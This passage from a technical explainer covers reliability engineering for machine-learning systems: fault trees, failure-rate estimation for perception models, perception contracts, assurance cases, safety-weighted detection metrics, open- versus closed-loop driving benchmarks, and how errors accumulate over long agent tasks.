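The team also lists remedies. For this deviation, Dong and colleagues suggest acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance whenever the detector is uncertain. A remedy can introduce new safety requirements, so the team repeats the study until no new ones appear. The guide words help people think of failures they would otherwise overlook, but only in flows shown in the diagram.

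A deviation can have several causes and consequences, so the next step is to write out each path from cause to consequence as a chain of events. One chain starts when the detector misclassifies an object, continues through the software that uses its output, and ends with the robot too close to the object.

### Fault trees and shared causes

A *fault tree* combines these chains into one diagram. The accident is at the top, the component failures are at the bottom, and logic gates connect them. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. For independent failures with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

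$$P_{\text{OR}} = 1-\prod_i (1-p_i) \approx \sum_i p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{AND}} = \prod_i p_i$$

The sum is a good approximation when the probabilities are small.

This example uses the braking system from the first section, with invented failure rates for encounters in which the car has to brake. The radar fails to track the pedestrian in 0.02% of encounters, the check for unfamiliar images wrongly rejects her in 0.03%, the neural network misses her for too long in 0.149%, and the brakes fail in 0.001%. Any one of these failures stops the system from braking, so an OR gate adds their rates, giving 0.2%. The car hits her only if the driver also doesn't brake in time, which happens in 5% of encounters. An AND gate multiplies the two rates, giving 0.01%, or one collision in 10,000 encounters.

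A safeguard can therefore either reduce the risk in a tree or add to it. The driver is behind an AND gate and reduces the risk twentyfold. The image check is meant to prevent unnecessary braking, so it would be behind an AND gate in a tree for that accident, but in this tree it is another possible source of failure.

Multiplying at an AND gate is correct only if the failures are independent. The previous section described inputs that are hard for every model, but components can also fail together because of something outside the models, such as a power cut or mud that covers two cameras at once. This is a *common-cause failure*. Engineers often account for it by assuming that a share $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables both components. If each fails with probability $p$, then

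$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2$$

Suppose each camera fails in one encounter in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail in one encounter in a million. With a $\beta$ of 5%, both fail in about one in 20,000, and almost all of that comes from the first term. Unless $\beta$ also fell, making each camera ten times as reliable would make the pair only about ten times as reliable, rather than the hundred times expected under independence.

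Driver and camera failures also share a cause, since darkness makes both more likely. Suppose a quarter of the braking system's failures happen on unlit roads, where the driver fails to brake in time in half of the encounters instead of 5%. The collision rate is then 0.0325%, more than three times the earlier result. Software agents have the same problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that ran the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates was invalid.

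### Setting a target for one component

Somebody has to decide how often the accident at the top of the tree may happen. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators use:

| Principle | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reduce the risk until further reduction would take unreasonable cost or effort | British law |
| Globally at least equivalent | Be at least as safe as comparable existing systems | French railway law |
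| Substantially equivalent | Match a device that is already on the market | American rules for medical devices |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Add no significant risk for the group with the lowest natural death rate | Compares the risk with natural deaths |

For many systems that use machine learning, they consider average human performance the most promising benchmark.

Engineers can use the fault tree in reverse, starting from a target for the whole system. Suppose the carmaker tolerates one collision in 10,000 encounters. If drivers fail in 5% of encounters, the braking system can fail in at most 0.2%. The radar, the image check and the brakes together account for 0.051%, which leaves 0.149% for the neural network. If drivers failed in 20% of encounters, the whole braking system could fail in only 0.05%. The other parts already exceed that, so the car would miss its target even with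 a perfect neural network. The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on the rest of the system, and engineers usually try several ways of dividing the allowed failures among the components to find out which is easiest to improve.

For the underwater robot, the obvious benchmark is how often human divers and remote operators damage what they inspect. Dong and colleagues note that there may not be enough data on this and urge the industry to collect it. Their tree therefore has no numerical target, so the case study can't show whether the robot's detector is good enough.

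### Estimating the model's failure rate

The robot's detector has a mean average precision of 0.917 on test images. This standard score combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. It isn't a probability, so it can't go into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues instead estimate $\lambda$, the probability that the model misclassifies the next input. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and calculate

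$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the share of real inputs that fall into cell $i$ (its part of the operational profile) and $\lambda_i$ is the probability of a wrong answer within that cell. If 0.01% of inputs fall into a cell and the model gets 20% of those wrong, the cell adds 0.002 percentage points to $\lambda$.

They first demonstrate the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The closest points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that everything in a cell has the same true label. They estimate how likely an input is to fall in each cell by placing a small, smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. Then they draw random points in each cell and count the model's mistakes. If a cell contains a labelled data point, they use its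 label as the right answer for the whole cell. If a cell is empty, they use the answer the model gives most often there.

Images have too many dimensions to divide into cells this way. If each cell spans a fifth of the brightness range, the space of 32-by-32-pixel images in three colours has $5^{3072}$ cells, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (8 for the robot's camera images, which have 196,608 values each) and estimate the operational profile from those. They pick a random sample of images, test each one with small random changes, and average the results, weighting each by how common the image is.

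| Model | Test error | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

These estimates are hard to accept as failure probabilities. Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$, and for the points in the square it is almost four times the new estimate. They attribute the low estimate to the model's robustness. Another likely reason is that the method treats the model's majority answer in an empty cell as the truth, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, no errors are counted there.

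The stated uncertainty doesn't cover this gap either. The published 97.5% upper bound for the points is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. That bound follows from the other published figures only if the number labelled variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound would be about 0.9%, which is still only half the test error.

For the photographs, a different model is better in each column. The adversarially trained one makes almost twice as many errors on ordinary test images, but its estimated $\lambda$ is less than a third of the other's. The estimate assumes that random changes are spread evenly within a cell, so each pixel can become up to about 25 brightness levels lighter or darker, independently of its neighbours. The adversarially trained model is the better choice for a buyer whose camera produces images this grainy. If the camera adds little noise, the test error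 is probably the better guide.

There is also some evidence in the method's favour. For a medical model that predicts COVID-19 severity in cancer patients from 11 inputs, it gave about the same result as 100,000 simple random samples. It also estimated that adversarial training improved the underwater robot's reliability, even though the training lowered the detector's mean average precision from 0.917 to 0.854. For a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and the estimate indicated that the training might do more harm than good.

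An average over all objects can still mislead. For the underwater robot, adversarial training lowered precision on the docking cage from 0.91 to 0.71, by far the largest drop for any object. A fault tree for failed docking would need a figure for the cage alone. Dong and colleagues make a similar point with traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is dangerous but the reverse mostly causes delay.

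They acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. An operational profile with many dimensions is hard to learn from sparse data, especially because developers often collect equal numbers of each class, whatever the real proportions are. Nobody has a dependable way of labelling empty cells, and voting fails in regions where the model does worse than chance. The real distribution of small changes is unknown, errors within a cell can be too rare to find without extensive testing, and testers can examine only a tiny fraction of the cells. They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. They may well be right for low-dimensional problems with plenty of data, but for images the assumptions seem to influence the result more than the tests do.

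### From frames to encounters

The probabilities in a fault tree must also be in compatible units. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first comes into view, so that they can treat successive inputs as independent. Their count leaves out the detector's behaviour in later frames, which matters a great deal for a braking system.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 3% of frames, and the car hits her only if it misses her in ten frames in a row, which is one second at ten frames a second. If misses are independent, the probability that a given stretch of ten frames contains only misses is

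$$0.03^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-16}$$

If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, because whatever caused the first is still there a tenth of a second later, the probability is

$$0.03 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 1.2\%$$

The second probability is about 20 trillion times the first, yet both detectors miss 3% of frames, so a test that reports only the miss rate gives the same result for both.

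An encounter is longer than ten frames. If it lasts four seconds, a run of ten misses can begin at any of 31 frames, and the detector with clustered misses has at least one run of ten or more in about 4.6% of encounters, which is the probability to use in the fault tree. If such an encounter happens once in 100 hours of driving, that is about one failure in 2,200 hours.

Zhao distinguishes systems that respond to occasional demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from those that run continuously, such as flight control. Engineers use a probability of failure per demand for the first kind and a failure rate per hour for the second. Emergency braking needs both measures. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is a failure on demand, but braking for no reason can happen at almost any time, so a rate per hour suits it better.

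SMIRK's five-image requirement from the first section (at most one miss per sequence, in 99% of sequences) partly accounts for clustering. The detector with independent misses would pass, at 99.2%, and the one with clustered misses would fail, at 96.5%. But a detector that missed one pedestrian out of every hundred in all of that pedestrian's frames, and never missed the others, would also pass. Counting whole encounters avoids this problem but leaves far fewer trials, since 3,000 frames may come from only 75 encounters.

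### 97% and one in a billion

According to the National Academies, the best image classifier gets 97.0% of ImageNet pictures right, while a safety-critical system must typically have an error rate of $10^{-9}$, or 99.9999999% accuracy.

The committee's 97% is the *top-5 accuracy* of the best model in *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019). This measure counts an answer as correct if the right label is anywhere among the model's five best guesses, and the exact figure is 97.1%. The model's first guess was right for 84.4% of pictures, which is what most readers would think the 97% measures. Five guesses are of little use to a braking module. The model was also no longer the best by 2025, when the committee published its report. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks in the section on calibration, gets the first guess right for 86.2% of pictures.

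The two figures also have different units. The 97% is a share of images, while the committee gives no unit for $10^{-9}$, which in aviation is a rate per flight hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every misclassified image caused a catastrophe, the permitted error rate per image would be about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, and the gap would be far wider than the committee suggests. If a catastrophe required ten misses in a row and misses were independent, a detector that missed 3% of images would fail about once in 50 billion hours, even with a pedestrian always in view, and would easily meet the target. So we can't tell from accuracy per image how large the gap is, or whether there is one.

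The committee's conclusion, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that engineers must design systems with lower failure rates than their machine-learning components can achieve alone. It suggests fault detection, components that report their own uncertainty, and radar and lidar for situations in which the camera fails. In a fault tree, each safeguard would be behind an AND gate, and would help only to the extent that it works when the camera's model has failed.

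### Proving that a vehicle stays safe

Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that a vehicle avoids an accident as long as its perception errors stay within a limit. Verifying the neural network itself is mostly out of reach because, according to the National Academies, verification methods are orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use. A *perception contract* avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box with a limited error. For every true state of the vehicle, such as its position in the lane, the contract specifies the set of readings the perception software may produce. The proof then covers the *closed loop*, in which each reading changes the steering and the steering changes what the camera sees next.

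A simplified example shows how such a proof works. Let $x_t$ be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and suppose the car leaves the lane beyond 0.8. The camera's reading is off by $e_t$, the controller corrects half of the distance it reads, and wind pushes the car by $d_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_t+e_t) + d_t$$

The contract limits $e_t$ to 0.2 metres either way, and wind never moves the car by more than 0.1. Then

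$$|x_{t+1}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}|x_t| + 0.1 + 0.1$$

If the car is within 0.4 metres of the centre, it will still be within $0.2+0.2=0.4$ metres after the next step, and after every later one. The proof holds for any sequence of errors within the limit, even if they cluster.

The proof guarantees nothing beyond the limit. Suppose the car is 0.4 metres from the centre and the camera is off by 0.8 metres. In the worst case, the car moves to 0.7 metres, just inside the lane. A second error of the same size could then take it to 0.85 metres, outside the lane. A single error of 1.2 metres could also take it out of the lane, from 0.4 to 0.9 metres.

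*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier work used such contracts to prove that a car with camera-based steering stays in its lane. But researchers have relied on testing to check whether the perception software keeps to the contract, because the software and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex to analyse.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a paper on automated aircraft landing, calculates how many samples such a test needs using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true value. It takes about 15,000 independent samples to be 95% confident that the true share of readings within the contract is at most one percentage point below the measured share. At ten readings a second, one percentage point amounts to a violation every ten seconds. If all 15,000 readings were within the contract,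 the rule of three would lower the limit on the violation rate to 0.02%, which still allows a violation about every eight minutes.

Some methods derive the error limit from training data. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) describes one that takes the largest training error in a region and adds a margin for the places between training examples. The margin depends on a Lipschitz constant, which here limits how much the error can change per metre. If the largest training error is 5 centimetres, no point is more than half a metre from a training example, and the error changes by at most 20 centimetres per metre, the limit is 15 centimetres. The method requires a correct value for the constant and covers only conditions in which distance from the training examples is a good measure of difficulty. Fog, for example, can make the error much larger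 even if the vehicle has not moved.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) reverses the direction with a contract that starts from the reading and gives a set that contains the true position with high probability. When the contract was used to land a small drone on a pad, the drone landed safely despite errors in its vision software, while a controller without the contract failed. This is good evidence that the method can work, though only for one drone and one task.

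A vehicle that could detect a violation might slow down or stop, but detection is difficult. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) points out that a monitor has no access to the right answer while the system is running. If the camera is the only sensor that measures the car's position in the lane, nothing on board can reveal that the camera's estimate is off by 1.2 metres. A perception contract therefore fits into a fault tree as a single component failure, "the perception error exceeds the limit". The proof covers what happens within the limit, and testing has to establish how often the error exceeds it.

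### Arguing the whole case

The last step is to write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Dong and colleagues use a notation made up of claims, the arguments that connect them, and evidence. Their top claim, that the underwater robot is acceptably safe, is vague, so they replace it with the claim that the robot meets all its safety requirements and add a side-claim that those requirements are sufficient. The hazard analysis and the choice of a tolerable risk support the side-claim, and the fault tree divides the main claim into claims about components.

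For the detector, the claim is that $\lambda$ is below the required limit with a stated confidence. Every assumption behind the estimate, such as that the data match the operational profile, becomes a side-claim that somebody has to defend. A reader who doubts an assumption can see which claims depend on it.

Object detection involves classifying an object when it first appears, locating it, doing so in time, and tracking it afterwards. Dong and colleagues develop only the argument about classification and leave the rest to future work. Their case does not yet cover long runs of missed frames, which would be a failure of timing or tracking. Zhao, one of Dong's co-authors, wrote in 2025 that the field still needed case studies covering the whole path from model to system.

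Pan and colleagues recommend that an assurance case also state in advance which changes, such as a new model or a new tool, would invalidate its evidence.

### Putting a number on confidence

An assurance case can include many probabilities but not the probability that its argument is right, and doubt about the argument can outweigh everything else. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in an argument that a system fails at most once in a billion hours. If the argument is wrong, the system might fail once in 100,000 hours. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected failure rate is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, 500 times the claimed rate.

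Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate such confidence for part of a case about an advanced AI model. The case argues that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to help attackers. They examined a fragment with seven parts, all of which have to be right. One way to combine the parts is to multiply the confidence in each. Another is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 1. With 99.3% confidence in each part,

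$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952 \qquad\qquad 1-7\times 0.007 = 0.951$$

So 95% confidence in even this small fragment requires 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete case has many more parts.

The two methods give similar results only when doubts are small. With 90% confidence in each of seven parts, multiplying gives 48%, while adding the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives 30%. Multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, whereas the second method gives a lower limit that holds however they are related. If all seven doubts had a single cause, the true figure would be 90%. Barrett and colleagues note that several separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence, but like backup models, they help less if they share a weakness.

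It is also unclear where the individual numbers should come from. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues used a version with language models in place of the experts. Others can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over informal judgement. But as the previous section showed, agreement among language models that have seen each other's answers is poor evidence that they are right.

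The objection to such numbers predates these models. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that the techniques could give implausible results. They found little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy in practice, and recommended further validation before relying on them to approve a critical system.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method for addressing this problem in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) summarises their view that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. Their method limits arguments to five standard forms, with strict conditions for each, so that reviewers can check the logic. It also requires people to search actively for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece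 of evidence might be wrong. One defeater for the underwater robot's case would be that the model labels the empty cells itself. Whoever writes the case has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk.

The method also involves judging how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, for example by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a carmaker claims that its detector fails in one encounter in 10,000, and a test of 1,000 encounters finds no failures. A detector that good would pass the test 90% of the time. One that failed in 1% of encounters would almost never pass, so passing is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But one that failed in one encounter in 1,000 would still pass 37% of the time, so passing does little to rule out that rate.

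Assurance 2.0 still allows some use of probabilities. Barrett and colleagues used its methods for combining them and, despite their results, still recommend Assurance 2.0, because the search for doubts improves a case and rough numbers help developers decide which doubts to address first. This use seems reasonable, since ranking doubts requires only that larger doubts get larger numbers, whereas releasing a system because confidence has reached 95% requires the 95% to be right. If a decision depends on a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby advise making it one of the claims inside the case, with its own evidence, as Dong and colleagues do with $\lambda$.

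## Why good component scores can mispredict system behaviour

A fault tree needs failure rates, but developers usually have benchmark scores. The model with the better score can make the less safe system, even when the score is accurate. Most scores give the same weight to errors that do very different amounts of harm. They also come from a fixed set of inputs, whereas in use a model's outputs affect its later inputs. And errors that are rare at each step can ruin most attempts at a task with a hundred steps.

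### A missed child and a missed parked car

Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, gives every object in a class the same weight, and developers then average it over the classes. If a test set contains as many pedestrians as cars, missing a child stepping off the kerb lowers a detector's score about as much as missing a car parked across the street.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that weights each object by how urgently the car needs to detect it and how badly a collision would hurt someone. Urgency depends mainly on the time until a collision, falling from close to 1 at one second to close to 0 at four. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. The most serious case in a scene counts sixteen times and the next most serious four times, so that detecting many low-risk objects can't offset a dangerous miss.

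The object safety score was tested on 4,995 frames from 159 simulated traffic scenes, each containing a collision. Precision averaged 0.996, recall 0.950, and the F1 score, which combines the two, 0.974. The safety score averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.02 to 1.00. In one scene, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. The safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the car came closer, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

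The contrast looks starker than it is because it compares averages with a range. Recall also varied, and fell to 0.67 in a few scenes. A stricter standard score, which subtracts misses and false alarms from 1, averaged only 0.46. The published formula would give about 0.95, so the team presumably required a closer match between detected and actual objects. The detector was a statistical model that misses objects at realistic rates, not a trained network. The experiment therefore shows that the two kinds of score can diverge, but not how often they do for real detectors. Gamerdinger and colleagues say that good detection and high safety go together in most scenes.

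The weights also contain value judgements. For a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the formulas give a severity of about 0.51 for a ten-year-old and 0.72 for a seventy-year-old, because older people are more likely to suffer serious injuries. Many people would want the child to be weighted at least equally. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020), uses a few fixed factors instead. Missing an object multiplies the score by 0.5 if a serious injury is likely and by 0 if a death is likely. For lane detection, *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) scores a drift out of the lane partly by what is next to the lane, such as oncoming traffic or a cycle path.

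### Testing the safety scores

A safety-weighted score improves on average precision only if it predicts crashes better. The test on the 159 scenes couldn't show this because the collisions were already in the data before anyone applied the simulated detector, so nothing the detector found or missed could cause or prevent one.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does report such a check. Its score takes into account the direction of an error because that affects the consequences. If a truck is 20 metres ahead, placing it at 25 metres and placing it at 15 metres are equally large errors, but the first may make the car brake too late, while the second only makes it brake early. For each object, the score is the share of the object that the detected box covers, as seen from the car, multiplied by a distance factor. That factor is 1 if the box is no farther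 away than the object, and smaller if the box is farther away. With 90% of the truck covered, the first error scores $0.9 \times 20/25 = 0.72$ and the second scores 0.90.

Liao and colleagues compared several metrics with the collision rate of a simulated vehicle that used the detectors to drive. The table gives the strength of each correlation.

| Metric | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
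| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in position, size and so on | 0.806 |
| Safety score alone | 0.814 |
| Average of the safety score and the nuScenes Detection Score | 0.925 |

The safety score alone did hardly better than the nuScenes score. The gain came from combining them, perhaps because the safety score covers only objects that the detector found, while the nuScenes score also counts misses and false alarms. The differences are less certain if the team compared only a few detectors. With ten, for example, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.92. A safety-weighted metric needs this kind of check, but this one used a simulator and one way of driving, and another planner might be sensitive to different errors.

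### Copying a driver and driving

Average precision and most of these safety scores come from *open-loop* tests, in which a model processes recorded data and its outputs have no effect. In a *closed-loop* test, usually in a simulator, the outputs control the car.

A planner that only continues whatever the car is already doing will look competent on recordings of human driving. When a pedestrian steps out in a recording, the human driver starts to brake, and the planner then receives the state of a braking car and correctly predicts more braking. If the same planner controls the car, nobody starts to brake, and the car hits the pedestrian. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real example, in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no camera images, matched the best open-loop results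 on a standard benchmark.

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad the difference can get for a model that imitates an expert. Say the model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would have been in. Over $T$ steps of a recording, the expected number of mistakes is $\varepsilon T$. When the model is in control, its first mistake may take it into a situation that the training data don't cover, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ costs $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected total is at most

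$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this allows about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 on the recording.

Feedback can also reduce the effect of component errors. A car that recalculates its plan ten times a second can recover from a single bad position estimate before it matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests don't show which errors the car would recover from, and proposes rating each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision.

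In a replayed recording, other road users also repeat their original movements regardless of what the tested car does. Cutting in just ahead of another car can therefore look safe, even though a driver on the road might brake hard or swerve. An overcautious planner gets a perfect score for keeping its distance in a recording but may wait indefinitely at a busy junction.

### Eight driving systems

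NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that tries to reduce these problems. It takes a system's plan for the next four seconds, simulates the car following it through recorded traffic, and calculates

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for causing no collision, $DAC$ for staying on the road, $TTC$ for keeping enough time before any potential collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress along the route. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in a simulator, where other road users react. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle.

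Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight driving systems that had complete scores on both, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had a correlation of -0.36 across seven systems. The negative sign is the desired one, since a smaller distance is better, but a correlation that weak could easily be chance.

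Eight systems are enough to show that the NAVSIM score correlates with closed-loop driving performance, but too few to measure the correlation precisely, since its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the three weakest systems, which rank last in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five the correlation is 0.6, which is common by chance with so few systems. The score is therefore useful for ruling out poor systems but not dependable for choosing among good ones. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same model differ by about 5 points, and most published results come from single runs.

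The collision measure, $NC$, correlated only weakly with the driving score (0.45), while progress correlated strongly (0.83). One reason is that all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score. The driving score is also not a measure of safety. It rewards finishing the route, and under one version of the rules, two penalties for driving too slowly lower it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A weak correlation with this score therefore doesn't show that $NC$ fails to predict crashes.

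The SafeDrive system scored best on the collision measure but ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving slowly and running out of time. But they also say that the comparison used scoring rules with a relaxed time limit and a separate measure for slow driving, so part of SafeDrive's poor result probably has another cause.

### Twenty checkpoints of one model

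When different systems are compared, differences in cameras, networks and training data can obscure how well a metric predicts driving performance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, avoided most of this problem by testing 20 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of two versions of their own driving model. The overall open-loop score and the progress measure correlated positively with closed-loop results. The two collision-related measures, $NC$ and $TTC$, correlated negatively, so checkpoints that looked better at avoiding collisions in recorded traffic tended to drive worse in the simulator. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because recorded traffic doesn't react to the model's driving.

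This is a useful warning, but such a sample can't establish a general rule. All the checkpoints date from after the tenth training epoch, when the model had stabilised, so the differences between them may be small compared with the variation between runs. Checkpoints from one training run also resemble each other. If one version happened to have better collision measures and the other drove better, that single difference could produce the whole negative correlation. Guo and colleagues did no significance tests.

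Guo and colleagues' finished model adds a ninth data point to the comparison of benchmarks. It would rank third on NAVSIM, with a score of 91.7, but sixth on Bench2Drive, with 65.0. Adding it lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.83. The model chooses between candidate plans using a scorer trained on NAVSIM's own formula, which may have raised its NAVSIM score more than it improved its driving.

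Closed-loop tests are also limited, because collisions are rare and a difference in their number may be due to chance. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested a method that concentrates perception on the places where an object would change the planner's decision. In 465 simulated drives, the car had 2 preventable collisions with this method and between 5 and 8 with four alternatives. If two systems were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 would occur about 11% of the time. The method significantly reduced unnecessary hard braking, which is far more common than collisions, and the paper's claims are limited to braking behaviour, not driving safety.

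### A hundred steps at 99%

An AI agent that carries out a long task also creates its own later inputs, because each step starts from the result of the previous ones. If every step succeeds with probability 99%, the steps are independent and any failure is final, the chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

The predicted chance of a flawless run depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If we know only that the steps in a 100-step run are right 99% of the time on average, the chance of a flawless run could be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 0 if every run contains exactly one error, and 99% if one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the others are perfect.

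Agents can also recover from errors, as when a coding agent runs its tests, reads the error message and tries again. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Recovery depends on noticing the error while it can still be undone. An agent can't recall a payment it has sent, and a second model that checks its work may miss the same errors.

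Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a further objection, about the individual tokens of a long text. They argue that only a few tokens are decisive, such as a factual claim or a logical operator, while the rest follow almost automatically. With $n$ tokens, of which $k$ are decisive,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

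where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for decisive and other tokens. They cite a study in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and they expect $k$ to grow more slowly than the text.

Concentrating errors in a few steps doesn't by itself make success more likely. Suppose 10 of 100 steps are decisive and the others never fail. If the error rate on the decisive steps is 1%, the chance of success is 90%. If it is 10%, the average over all 100 steps is 1% and the chance of success is 35%, slightly worse than if the errors were spread evenly. The argument is therefore grounds for optimism only if models are good at the decisive steps, and Arbuzov and colleagues assume that errors are more common there. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one benchmark, and they leave the extension from tokens to an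 agent's reasoning steps to future work.

A refund agent's success might depend mainly on checking the customer's identity and entering the right amount. If it takes thirty steps, and most involve looking up information or writing polite replies, its average accuracy across all the steps would be a poor guide to how often it pays the wrong person.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success falls with the length of a whole task, which avoids having to define a step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs. Agents attempt more than a hundred software tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With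 $t$ for the human time, $h$ for the 50% horizon and $\beta$ for the steepness of the curve,

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. In January, METR (2026) raised the 50% estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes using a new set of tasks. Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

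These numbers can be compared with the simple model of accumulating errors. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon, because $0.5^{0.32} \approx 0.8$. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes. The estimate of 27 minutes means that the agent failed more of the short tasks than a constant risk would predict, and completed more of the long ones. Some tasks are probably hard for it whatever their length. (Repeated attempts at the same task would help to distinguish this from bad luck, as with the two agents that both scored 80%.)

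Part of the gap may come from the measurement. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that how long the tasks take humans is very uncertain. If some tasks labelled as one hour really take three, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and, for the most capable models, raises the 50% horizon. One correction would cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public also lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40% and reduces the 80% horizons of most recent models.

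Even at the 80% horizon, one attempt in five fails, which is far more than most companies would accept for unattended work. Extending the November curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is probably much too pessimistic. Few tasks are that short, and a curve fitted mainly to longer tasks predicts rare failures on easy ones poorly. Anyone who needs 99% reliability on ten-minute tasks has to measure it by running many tasks of that length.

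### Failures between components

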